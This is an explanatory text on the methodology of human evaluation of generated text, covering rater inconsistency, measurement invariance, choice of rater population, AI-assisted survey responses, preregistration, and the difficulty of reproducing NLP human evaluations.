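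| An opinion formed on the spot | The score changes with the wording, order or layout | Vary these features and report how far the scores move |
| A different reading of the question | The rater's scores are stable, but the disagreement shrinks when the question becomes more specific | Define the term or split the question |
| A difference of taste or value | The disagreement survives the other checks and fits the rater's other views and choices | Keep the scores and report the difference |

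In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues apply these distinctions to the ratings that companies use to train language models. They trace the idea of non-attitudes, or answers with no opinion behind them, to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave barely related answers. People with no opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

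An opinion formed on the spot contains more information. A rater who prefers reply A to reply B on 75% of occasions has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to train a model on that preference. But the answer may depend on something irrelevant. In classic experiments, people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher score when they rated each separately.

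The tests in the table overlap. A rater who forms an opinion on the spot may think of different considerations on different days, and so can also fail a repeat test. Repeating some texts unchanged and others with new wording helps separate the two causes, but some cases will still require judgement.

### Unstable scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable scores in two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored their replies. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a program that compares meanings to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in *PluriHarms*.

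In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had scored exactly the same prompt and reply from the same model. The gaps averaged 35 points. The researchers sorted the cases by likely cause:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- They classed 14 as preferences formed on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and later a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
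- They put four down to confusion or inattention. In one, a model had merely repeated the user's words, and the rater scored this at 47 and at 1.
- They classed one as a real but unsettled opinion, about a model that agreed with a political statement.

*PluriHarms* compared prompts on similar subjects. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and a score of 0 to a similar request in different technical language. Across the three pairs of prompts that the paper treated as equivalent, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons.

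*PluriHarms* then split its raters at the median into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. To see whether this difference affected decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the cut-off for harmful. They report that removing the less consistent half flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

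### How far to trust these figures

Ghafouri and colleagues examined only cases that already had a large gap, so the 25 non-attitudes don't show that more than half of all ratings reflect no opinion. The 25 are less than 4% of the 683 PRISM pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are from this selection. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear, because an appendix lists 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, with an inconsistent share of 55%.

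The classification also relied heavily on the content of the conversation. All 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, as were seven of the eight with factual questions and none of the other 18. The researchers see this pattern as support for their categories, but it is partly a product of their coding rules, which required judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content. A person who scored "You're welcome!" at 100 and later at 50 may have been scoring the preceding conversation.

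The *PluriHarms* figure of 240 inconsistent pairs is harder to defend. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. Their detailed results show that in about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Those raters did what the researchers expected, but the paper still counts them as inconsistent.

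Some of the "equivalent" pairs are debatable too. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the second asks for "detailed steps" to discover an app's vulnerabilities and has no such restriction. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and someone else might reasonably consider the second prompt more dangerous.

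The 18.6% seems to combine two results. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did, which makes 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, removing the less consistent raters flipped only about 11% of the labels. *PluriHarms* deliberately includes many prompts that people disagree about, so its labels should flip more easily than those in ordinary data.

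Another problem is that the measure of inconsistency behind these results can count careful distinctions as inconsistency. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the spread of a rater's scores within a theme with the spread in random sets of that rater's scores. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild privacy requests from serious ones will have a wide spread and look inconsistent, while one who gives every privacy request a 90 will look consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters seemed stricter.

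### Inattention and noise

Inattention is unlikely to explain all of this disagreement, so clearer tasks and better screening would probably not remove it entirely. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and scored clear cases consistently, and that they varied with the wording and type of content. Inattention still explains some cases, including those where the researchers suspect that a rater had not read a reply.

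Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for example by giving each rater a separate error rate. The researchers answer that different causes need different treatment. A single noise term treats non-attitudes and opinions formed on the spot as the same kind of error, although only the opinions contain any information about what a person values. The researchers also note that less consistent raters were more lenient, so the inconsistency was not symmetrical.

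The argument about different causes is the stronger of the two. A model with a severity term for each rater, like the many-facet Rasch model, can already adjust for leniency. But no model can distinguish a 3 that was a guess from a 3 that was a firm belief using only one score per rater. The researchers also leave open whether filtering or reweighting the ratings would improve trained models.

Collecting the necessary repeats doesn't have to cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's texts, with at least 20 other texts between the first rating and the repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. These repeats would identify unstable raters, but they can't separate non-attitudes from opinions formed on the spot, and they would miss raters who have understood the question differently.

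### When "helpful" has two meanings

Suppose some raters take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean emotionally supportive. In the invented study, reply 1 comforts the user but gives no advice, and reply 4 gives good advice curtly. The two groups might score the replies for helpfulness like this.

| Reply | Raters who mean "informative" | Raters who mean "supportive" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
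| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |

Both replies look mediocre by their mean scores, though each kind of rater thinks one of them is excellent. Everyone might give the same scores again a week later. Test-retest reliability would then be perfect, and a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the question worked well. Screening out inconsistent raters wouldn't help, because there would be none.

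The question lacks *measurement invariance*, because it works differently in the two groups of raters. In the reflective model, with a constant added, the score from group g is

x = ν_g + λ_g F + e,

where F is the text's standing on the construct, ν_g is the group's starting level and λ_g is its loading. Invariance requires both groups to have the same ν and the same λ. If ν differs, one group gives higher scores to equally good texts. If λ differs, one group's scores respond more strongly to the construct.

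*Differential item functioning*, a term from educational testing, means that an item breaks this condition. To test for it, researchers compare the groups' answers about texts that are equally good on the intended quality. Suppose the researcher intends "helpful" to mean informative and has a separate, trusted score S for how informative each reply is. Raters answer yes or no to "Is this reply helpful?", and

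log(odds of yes) = α + βS + γG + δ(S × G),

where G is 0 for one group of raters and 1 for the other. If the question works the same way in both groups, γ and δ are zero. With δ at zero and γ at 0.7, the second group has about twice the odds of saying yes at every level of S. If the second group mostly judges support, its answers will depend less on how informative a reply is, and δ will be negative.

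This test needs a trustworthy S that works the same way in both groups, so researchers can't use it in a study with only one question. They also need to know which groups to compare. If half the nurses and half the engineers read "helpful" as supportive, comparing the two professions won't reveal the different readings. Researchers can find such differences through cognitive interviews without guessing the groups first. Eckman and colleagues describe how survey researchers may spend weeks or months testing and revising questions until most people understand them in the same way.

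Ghafouri and colleagues treat informativeness and supportiveness as different constructs that share the label "helpful", but the disagreement could also be about values. A rater may know that the word covers both and think information matters more. One way to find out is to ask raters about information and support separately. If they all agree that reply 1 is supportive and uninformative but still disagree about which reply a distressed user should get, they differ in their values rather than their perceptions, and no definition of "helpful" will resolve that.

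### Choosing the population

Before recruiting raters, a researcher needs to define the *target population*, the people whose judgement the scores should represent. For a medical chatbot, this might be clinicians if the scores measure whether its advice is safe, and patients if they measure whether its replies are comforting. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) points out that the majority isn't always the right reference. Straight raters may outvote gay raters on whether an anti-gay post is offensive, although the post harms gay people.

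*Crowd workers* are quick and cheap to recruit. According to studies that Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter cite, they are younger and more educated than the general population, have lower incomes, and spend more time at home and alone. Their time alone could matter when they evaluate replies to lonely people.

*Experts* can notice faults that others miss, but they are scarce and expensive, and a doctor can't say on a patient's behalf whether a message was comforting. *Users* of a system are often the target population, and their feedback comes from real use. But users who click a rating button may differ from those who don't, and people who disliked the system may already have left.

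Organisers of a *representative panel* recruit people at random from the population, which avoids most self-selection at the start, though some people still refuse or drop out. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter reproduce a Pew Research Center comparison in which several survey samples had average errors of 5.8 to 8.1 percentage points across 20 known benchmarks. Pew's own randomly recruited panel averaged 7.8 points, no better than most of the volunteer samples listed.

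Unrepresentative raters bias an average only if the people who take part would give different ratings from those who don't. The bias is approximately

Cov(p, y) / p̄,

where p is a person's chance of taking part, y is the rating that person would give, and p̄ is the average chance. Suppose half the population would give a reply a 4 and the other half a 2, so the population average is 3. If people in the first half are twice as likely to take part, a sample of 90 might contain 60 of them and 30 of the others. The sample average would be 3.33.

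*Weighting* can correct this. Each of the 60 gets a weight of 0.75 and each of the 30 a weight of 1.5, so both halves count equally and the average returns to 3. But weighting reduces precision. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 90 to 80.

Survey researchers have several ways of choosing weights. In *raking*, they adjust the weights for one characteristic at a time, such as age or education, and repeat until the weighted sample matches the population on all of them. In *propensity weighting*, they estimate each person's chance of being in the sample and give more weight to people with a low chance. In *multilevel regression and poststratification*, they instead estimate the average answer in many small groups, then average those estimates, weighting each group by its share of the population.

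These methods can correct only for characteristics the researcher has measured. If lonely people rate replies differently and nobody asked about loneliness, weighting by age won't remove the bias. Researchers also often collect only about three ratings per text, and Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter note that so few people can't represent a population. If all three are under 30, there is no older rater to give extra weight to. Eckman and Gordon's course also describes copying labels from an underrepresented group to restore the balance. This makes the group count for more, but it adds no information about what other members of the group would have said.

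The problem is less serious for training data. In their earlier paper, Eckman and colleagues say the labels for each text need not reflect the population's views, provided the labels as a whole do. Someone who wants to know how the public would judge one particular reply can't rely on this.

### Writers and general readers judge fiction

The choice of raters can decide which system wins. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared prose by people with prose by language models in a preregistered study. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors.

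In the first condition, the models worked from the same instructions as the writers, including 20 sample excerpts. In the second, the researchers trained separate versions of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, a process called *fine-tuning*. The first condition produced 150 pairs of passages and the second produced 90, with one passage in each pair written by a person and the other by a model.

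Two groups judged the pairs without knowing who or what had written them. Three of the 28 writers judged each pair, and none judged their own work. Each pair was also judged by 19 or 21 general readers from a pool of 516 graduates on Prolific. The readers chose the better-written passage and, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. This gave 10,920 choices.

| Model | Question | Writers: odds ratio | Writers choosing AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers choosing AI |
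|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With instructions only | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| With instructions only | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios are easy to misread. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Every choice for one passage is also a choice against the other, so if p is the share of choices for AI,

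odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))².

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that writers chose the AI passage nearly three times as often as the human one. The percentages for the fine-tuned models come from the paper, and the others are calculated with the formula. By the same formula, writers in the first condition chose human passages about 2.5 to 2.8 times as often as AI ones, although Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this preference as six- to eight-fold.

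When the models were given only instructions, the writers clearly preferred the human passages, while general readers modestly preferred the AI passages on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, though the writers' preference on quality was slight. A study with only one group would have missed the disagreement between them, and a study of only the fine-tuned models would have found much less of it.

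The writers may have noticed clichés that general readers didn't mind. In the first condition, the writers were less likely to prefer passages that an AI detector scored as more machine-like, and Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that the density of clichés explains 16% of that effect. General readers showed no such dislike. But the 28 writers had also produced the human passages, so they may share a taste from similar training, and they are a small sample of literary experts.

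The writers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. For quality in the first condition, Fleiss's kappa was 0.41 among writers and 0.08 among general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the general readers' low agreement to diverse tastes. It could equally mean that many of them had only a weak preference and would have chosen differently the next day. Readers had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, which discourages random clicking, but the study doesn't report repeating any pairs to distinguish stable tastes from opinions formed on the spot.

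The general readers also weren't a sample of the book-buying public, although the paper says they generally represent it. All were native-born residents of the United States or United Kingdom with degrees and a perfect approval record on Prolific. A publisher could use the results as a first indication of what educated online workers like, but would need different raters to predict sales.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

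Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the readers' written explanations through an AI detector and excluded anyone who seemed to have used a chatbot. A chatbot's answer isn't the opinion of anyone in the target population. Chatbot answers can also make the data look more reliable, because raters who ask the same model for a score will give matching answers, which raises alpha.

The most direct evidence on how often workers use AI to complete online studies comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026). The study matched ChatGPT histories donated by workers with their records on an online research platform, covering 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. Workers used AI in only 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. Although 68% of the workers had used AI for a submission at least once, 5% of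 workers accounted for 64% of assisted submissions.

These workers used ChatGPT every week, so they may have relied on it more than other workers do. But people who cheat regularly might be less willing to donate their histories, and the histories wouldn't show use of other chatbots. The figure also comes from only one platform, which the study calls high quality.

AI use can be far more common on other platforms. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey with about 50 people each on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. They suspected AI use in 8% of responses on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They identified these responses mainly by recording when people copied the survey's text and pasted in outside text, and by asking people directly whether they had used AI. Asking alone would have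 found no AI use on Prolific, because nobody there admitted it.

A separate worry is that an *AI agent*, a program that operates a web browser by itself, could complete whole studies. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon et al., 2026) recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. It detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer elsewhere, and the flagged responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human respondents were a much larger problem.

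Prolific funded that study and built its detector. The detector correctly classified all 249 test surveys, but Sean Westwood, a critic quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, says outside researchers can't check it. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some who failed may have been careless people rather than programs, and the two studies used different tests, so the gap between their results is hard to interpret.

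Raters' use of AI is easiest to detect when they write something. Even then, *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that text detectors' performance fell towards chance when an AI agent imitated a specific kind of person throughout a survey. Combining clues from the agent's behaviour worked better. Fast answers aren't a reliable clue. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though not a statistically significant difference.

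A score from 1 to 5 contains no writing to analyse for signs of AI use. Half of the AI-assisted submissions that Guntuku found involved restricted answers like these, which the platform's detector doesn't cover. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from other people, but couldn't tell whether a chatbot had chosen those answers or the participants had clicked carelessly. The suspected users did worse on a comprehension question that current chatbots answer correctly, which makes careless clicking quite plausible.

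*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for checking answers that raters may have taken from a language model. The researcher has language models label the same texts, then checks whether two raters' answers are still related after accounting for the models' labels. Two people who read the texts should share some judgements that the models don't. If their answers match only where both follow the models, they have probably added nothing. The method could penalise an honest rater who happens to judge texts as the models do, so it seems safer as a reason to look more closely than as grounds for refusing payment.

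### An average, a distribution or separate groups

Researchers have to decide how to report ratings that disagree. An average is practical when a company has to choose one default model for everybody, because it gives every rater a say. Averaging also cancels out much of the disagreement that comes from inattention or passing moods. But an average is misleading when raters have answered different questions, as in the "helpful" example.

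Reporting the *distribution* of ratings shows how raters split, and the researcher does not have to decide which side is right. This is valuable for judgements of harm, where a reply that seriously upsets one person in ten may be unacceptable even if the other nine like it. But an even split can mean either that half the raters feel strongly each way or that everyone guessed. Asking the same raters to rate the reply again helps to distinguish these cases.

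*Group results* are most useful when the groups have different expertise or different stakes. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, when the models had instructions alone, writers preferred the AI text on quality in 27% of their choices and general readers in 57%. Three writers and 19 general readers judged each pair of texts, so pooling all the choices gives AI about 53%, while counting the two groups equally gives it about 42%. Which side wins therefore depends on how much weight each group gets, and neither average describes either group.

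Some differences between groups reflect stable characteristics. *PluriHarms* found that education and experience of toxic content, together with the subject of the prompt, helped explain why people disagreed about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such personal characteristics hardly predicted how inconsistent a rater was. These findings are compatible, since a person's background may influence their opinion without making it more consistent.

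Researchers can also infer groups of raters from the ratings themselves. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026), ten people labelled 3,000 social media comments about immigration as racist or not. The strictest labelled 1,575 comments racist and the most lenient 379, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39. The paper's model identified two groups of raters and gave each comment a severity score for each group. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.60. The model places every rater in at most one group, so it can't represent someone who partly shares both views. Ten raters are also too few to show how common either view is among people in general.

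## Preregistration and repeatable evaluations

Researchers often make choices such as how to report disagreement between raters only after they have the ratings. By then they can see which option favours the system they expected to win.

### Choices that stay open

Even the 18 invented scores allow several ways of calculating system A's lead, and a researcher could defend most of them.

| Analysis | A's mean | B's mean | Gap |
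|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all scores | 4.11 | 2.22 | 1.89 |
| Use each reply's median score | 4.33 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| Drop Rater 3 as too strict | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Drop Rater 2 as out of line with the others | 3.83 | 2.17 | 1.67 |
| Drop reply 5 because its prompt was unusual | 4.11 | 2.50 | 1.61 |
| Drop Rater 3 and reply 2 | 4.75 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| Drop Rater 2 and reply 5 | 3.83 | 2.50 | 1.33 |

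A wins every time because its lead is large, but the size of that lead varies by 0.92 points, about twice the lead that language models had over people in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues. These choices would matter less in a bigger study, where each rater or reply counts for less, but the differences between good systems are also much smaller than 1.89.

Researchers can also choose which quality to put in the headline. Suppose two systems are equally good, and a researcher compares them on five unrelated qualities, testing each at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is

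1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23.

A halo effect lowers the chance of at least one false positive across the five tests, because the tests then partly repeat one another. If the five ratings always moved together, the chance would fall to 5%. Testing each quality at the 1% level also lowers it to about 5%, but readers can check that correction only if they know how many qualities the researcher tested.

Someone who runs a single test can have the same problem, which the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call the "garden of forking paths". A researcher sees from the scores that Rater 3 is strict and reasonably drops Rater 3. If the scores had been different, the same researcher might have kept Rater 3 and dropped a prompt, also for a good reason. The usual 5% error rate applies only if the analysis would have been the same whatever the data looked like.

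Researchers studying generated text have options that psychologists studying people don't. They can generate a new batch of replies in minutes and keep the better batch, or switch to a newer version of the model halfway through a study.

### Fixing the plan in advance

In *preregistration*, researchers write down their hypotheses, design and analysis before they see the data, and a website such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted stores the plan with a date. Medical researchers set up the first registries in the 1960s, originally to help recruit patients for trials. The modern form began in parapsychology, according to a history cited in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023). Martin Johnson, the editor of a new parapsychology journal, introduced it in 1974 to make experiments more rigorous.

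Researchers may depart from the plan if they report what they changed and why. They may also run analyses that the plan doesn't mention, as long as they label them as exploratory. An *exploratory* analysis looks for patterns that might be worth testing later, whereas a *confirmatory* analysis tests a hypothesis the researcher held before seeing the data. If a researcher notices that system A does especially well with bereaved users, that finding is exploratory, and its p-value means little because the researcher could have noticed many other patterns. A new set of messages from bereaved users would allow a confirmatory test.

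In a *registered report*, peer reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, and the journal promises to publish the paper if the researchers follow the plan, whatever they find. This removes the advantage that positive results normally have in getting published. Reviewers can also point out a confusing question while there is still time to change it.

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, proposed preregistration and registered reports for natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes text generation. They found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration, and only two of those included their own preregistration plan. They knew of no NLP journal that offered registered reports.

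Deciding when an NLP study begins can be hard in practice, because many researchers use test sets that have been public for years. Van Miltenburg and colleagues distinguish the existing datasets, the model's output and the human judgements. They think a plan is usually still worthwhile if the datasets exist but the output and the scores don't. They also suggest registering only the human evaluation. For ratings of generated text, that would mean fixing the plan before anyone rates the replies, and preferably before anyone reads them, since a researcher who has read all the replies may already know which system will score best.

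### A plan for the empathy comparison

The plan below is for a larger version of the invented study. It covers the main questions on the AsPredicted form and adds some that matter for generated text.

| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Data so far | Six pilot replies with 18 scores. Nobody has generated any replies for the main study. |
| Hypothesis | System A's replies will have a higher average empathy score than system B's. |
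| Prompts | 100 messages, drawn at random from a named collection of requests for support. Both systems answer all of them. The list accompanies the plan. |
| Versions and settings | The exact version name of each system, the same instructions, a temperature (the setting for randomness) of 0.7, and one reply per message, all within one week. Keep the first reply, even if it is a refusal. |
| Raters | 12 adults who have looked for emotional support online in the past year. Each rates all 200 replies over four sessions, in a separate random order and without system names. |
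| Exclusions | Each session includes four warm replies shown under the wrong message. A rater fails a check by agreeing that such a reply identifies what the person feels. Replace anyone who fails more than three of the 16 checks, before calculating any results. Exclude nobody for strictness. |
| Main outcome | Average agreement, from 1 to 5, with three statements: the reply identifies what the person feels, connects the feeling to what happened, and expresses concern. |
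| Analysis | A linear model that compares the systems and allows for differences between messages, between raters, and in how each message and rater affects the gap. One two-sided test at the 5% level. |
| Stopping rule | Stop when 12 accepted raters have finished. Run no tests before then and recruit nobody afterwards. |
| Exploratory analyses | Fluency, helpfulness, and differences between types of message. |

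With the variance components from the invented study, this design has about 80% power to detect a gap of 0.3 points. A real pilot would give better estimates of those components.

The rule about refusals can change the result. Suppose system A refuses five of the 100 messages, raters give each refusal a 1, and its other replies average 4.00. A's overall average is then 3.85, but a researcher who removed the refusals as technical failures would report 4.00. The difference of 0.15 points is half of the gap that the study was designed to detect.

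A preregistered stopping rule keeps researchers from ending data collection just because the latest result is significant. If two systems are equally good and a researcher tests for a difference at five evenly spaced points during data collection, stopping as soon as it is significant, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

A vaguer plan, such as "We will exclude careless raters," would have much less effect because the researcher could still decide which raters were careless after seeing their scores. Even the detailed plan doesn't show that the three statements measure empathy, because a researcher can preregister a bad question.

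### The case against

Søgaard and colleagues discuss preregistration through a dialogue between Zeny, who defends it, and Socart, who doubts it. They assume that reviewers assess the preregistered plans, as in registered reports.

Socart's main worry is that preregistration would discourage exploration. Many useful NLP papers began with curiosity about how a model behaves and reported findings that nobody on the project could have predicted. If reviewers trust preregistered work more, supervisors may steer students towards safe hypotheses. Zeny replies that exploratory work would not need a plan. Socart then points out that exploratory work is easy to present as hypothesis testing, since a researcher with an unexpected result can usually find an older paper that predicted it and claim to have tested that prediction.

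Socart also doubts that preregistration would prevent selective reporting. For example, Hippocrates could examine wounded soldiers with two hypotheses in mind, one about the heart and one about the brain, then register only the one the data seem to support and never mention the other. Zeny answers that researchers should register before collecting data. Socart replies that this would help only the few NLP papers that collect new data.

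That reply is weak for human ratings, which researchers normally collect afresh for each study. Socart's argument about negative results is also weak here. The argument is that one success shows a technique can help, but showing that it never helps would require trying every setting. The claim in the empathy plan covers only two named versions and one collection of messages, so a gap close to zero with a small margin of error would be informative.

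Two of Socart's other arguments also apply to rating studies. The first is that a researcher could register an idea quickly to claim it, discouraging others who would have done it better. Van Miltenburg and colleagues had partly answered this by noting that researchers can keep a registered plan private until they finish. The second is that people who have publicly predicted a result may try harder to find it. This is plausible, but the dialogue supports it with invented cases rather than data.

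Søgaard and colleagues recommend requiring preregistration only for confirmatory research where a false positive could do serious harm, such as work on medical or legal systems. Elsewhere, they argue, mistakes do little harm because other researchers can quickly repeat the work and correct them. This argument is reasonable for code and public test sets but much weaker for human evaluations, which other researchers can seldom repeat, as the attempts described below show.

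### Psychology's experience

Psychologists have used preregistration for longer, and their record is mixed. The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from registered reports. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The 96% figure is hard to believe unless researchers or journals are leaving out failures. However, the comparison wasn't an experiment, and researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

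When a preregistered plan is not peer reviewed, its value depends more on whether anyone compares the paper with the plan. Aline Claesen and colleagues made this comparison for articles with a preregistration badge published in *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Of the 27 preregistered studies, 25 departed from their plans, and all departures were disclosed in only one of those 25. Many departures may have been harmless, but readers who trusted the badge would not have known about the undisclosed ones.

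Aba Szollosi and others, cited by van Miltenburg and colleagues, argue that preregistration may make research more transparent without improving scientific reasoning or theory. Registering a plan in advance doesn't improve a theory that makes no clear predictions. This criticism applies to empathy ratings, because few researchers have a theory of why one chatbot should seem more empathetic than another.

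In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues, who included some of the leading advocates of preregistration, reported that four laboratories had replicated new findings in 86% of attempts. They credited practices that included preregistration and large samples. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024, after critics compared it with its registered plans. The team had written that the paper's analyses were preregistered, but the plans didn't cover the central analysis of how often findings replicated. Critics could prove the misstatement only because the plans were public. The team accepted the retraction because of it and disputed the journal's other concerns.

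### Twenty-five models and a changed plan

Some researchers who evaluate generated text already work from registered plans, including Chakrabarty and colleagues in their study of fiction. More recently, Contreras (2026) listed the changes made to a registered plan. That study, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether language models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. Each of the 25 models answered 300 questions about its own habits 30 times. A factor analysis of the answers produced five scales, such as guardedness and verbosity. People and model raters then judged the models' replies to everyday prompts on the same five qualities.

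The models' descriptions of themselves barely matched the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). An appendix lists the departures from the registered plan, including these.

| Plan | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 25 named models | Three dropped and three added, with version changes for several others | Problems with access, and a balance of model sizes |
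| Human ratings only | 151 people rated 300 replies, and three model raters judged all 2,500 | Higher reliability and more replies |
| Let a statistical rule choose the number of factors | The rule suggested 19, and Contreras chose five | The extra factors were small and hard to interpret |
| Judge the five-factor model by standard measures of fit | It fell far short on two of them, so Contreras relied on whether the factors reappeared in a second half of the data | Strict models seldom fit broad traits |

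The appendix also reports a correction. Some questions on each scale ran in the opposite direction from the rest, and an earlier version of the analysis averaged all the answers without first reversing the scores for those questions. For guardedness, the faulty scores correlated at −0.42 with the correct ones. The correction removed a positive correlation between self-described and human-rated guardedness that the earlier version had reported. It also weakened the evidence that the models' self-descriptions shared something with model raters' judgements that human ratings lacked. The main conclusion did not change.

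Readers can see from this record that the choice of five factors came after the data, and can give it less weight. One of the failed measures, CFI, was supposed to exceed 0.90 but came out at 0.53, or 0.65 in a more flexible model. Without the plan, readers would see only that the factors reappeared in the second half of the data, and might not realise that this check replaced a failed test.

Contreras's reasons for adding model raters are also open to challenge. One was reliability, but the model raters agreed with one another less than the plan required on three of the five qualities. This matters less because the human ratings remained the main evidence.

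The plan didn't reveal the scoring error, since researchers can follow a plan and still make a mistake in the code. Public data and code are more useful for finding such errors, and Contreras released both. The list of changes is also the author's own account, and the retracted replication paper shows why someone else should check that list against the registered plan.

### Trying to repeat human evaluations

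Preregistration limits what researchers can do with one set of ratings. A different team can also check a result by collecting new ratings. The ReproHum project planned to do this for a range of published NLP studies, with several teams repeating each one, to learn which features make an evaluation more repeatable.

The project ran into trouble before collecting any ratings. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's search for suitable studies among papers published at a leading conference and in a leading journal between 2018 and 2022.

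| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Papers found by the search | 177 |
| Papers that fitted the project's limits | 116 |
| Papers whose authors replied | 45 |
| Papers whose authors gave enough detail to continue | 20 |
| Papers with all the necessary details, after further questions | 15 |
| Experiments chosen from those papers | 6 |
| Chosen experiments with no known flaws | 1 |

Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers contained enough public information for someone to repeat the evaluation. The number of raters was unclear in 59 papers and the type of rater in 37. Some authors replied but couldn't help, most often because they had left a position, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. Some company researchers couldn't share details for business reasons.

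Belz and colleagues say that 13% of papers (apparently 15 of 116) were cheap enough to repeat and had enough information to do so. They had already removed studies that would cost more than $2,000 in rater payments or that needed specialists such as doctors, so the repeatable share of all human evaluations is probably lower. But some authors who never replied may have had complete records.

Details missing from a study's report matter because small features of a study can change its results. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, for example, the screen layout affected how often raters labelled tweets as hate speech. If a second team has to guess the layout and gets a different result, nobody can tell whether the original finding was wrong or the team guessed the wrong layout.

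Belz and colleagues also found errors or bugs in five of the six chosen experiments, some serious enough to make the conclusions unsafe. They kept the studies anonymous to protect the researchers' reputations. Reiter (2023), a member of the team, says in the blog post *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* that all the experiments they examined closely had flaws. The team was still finding new problems when the paper went to press, which may explain the difference. Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such flaws are, but the team did not choose them because they looked suspicious.

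*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the field, notes that software bugs can persist even when results reproduce. For example, two teams that use the same faulty script may get the same wrong answer.

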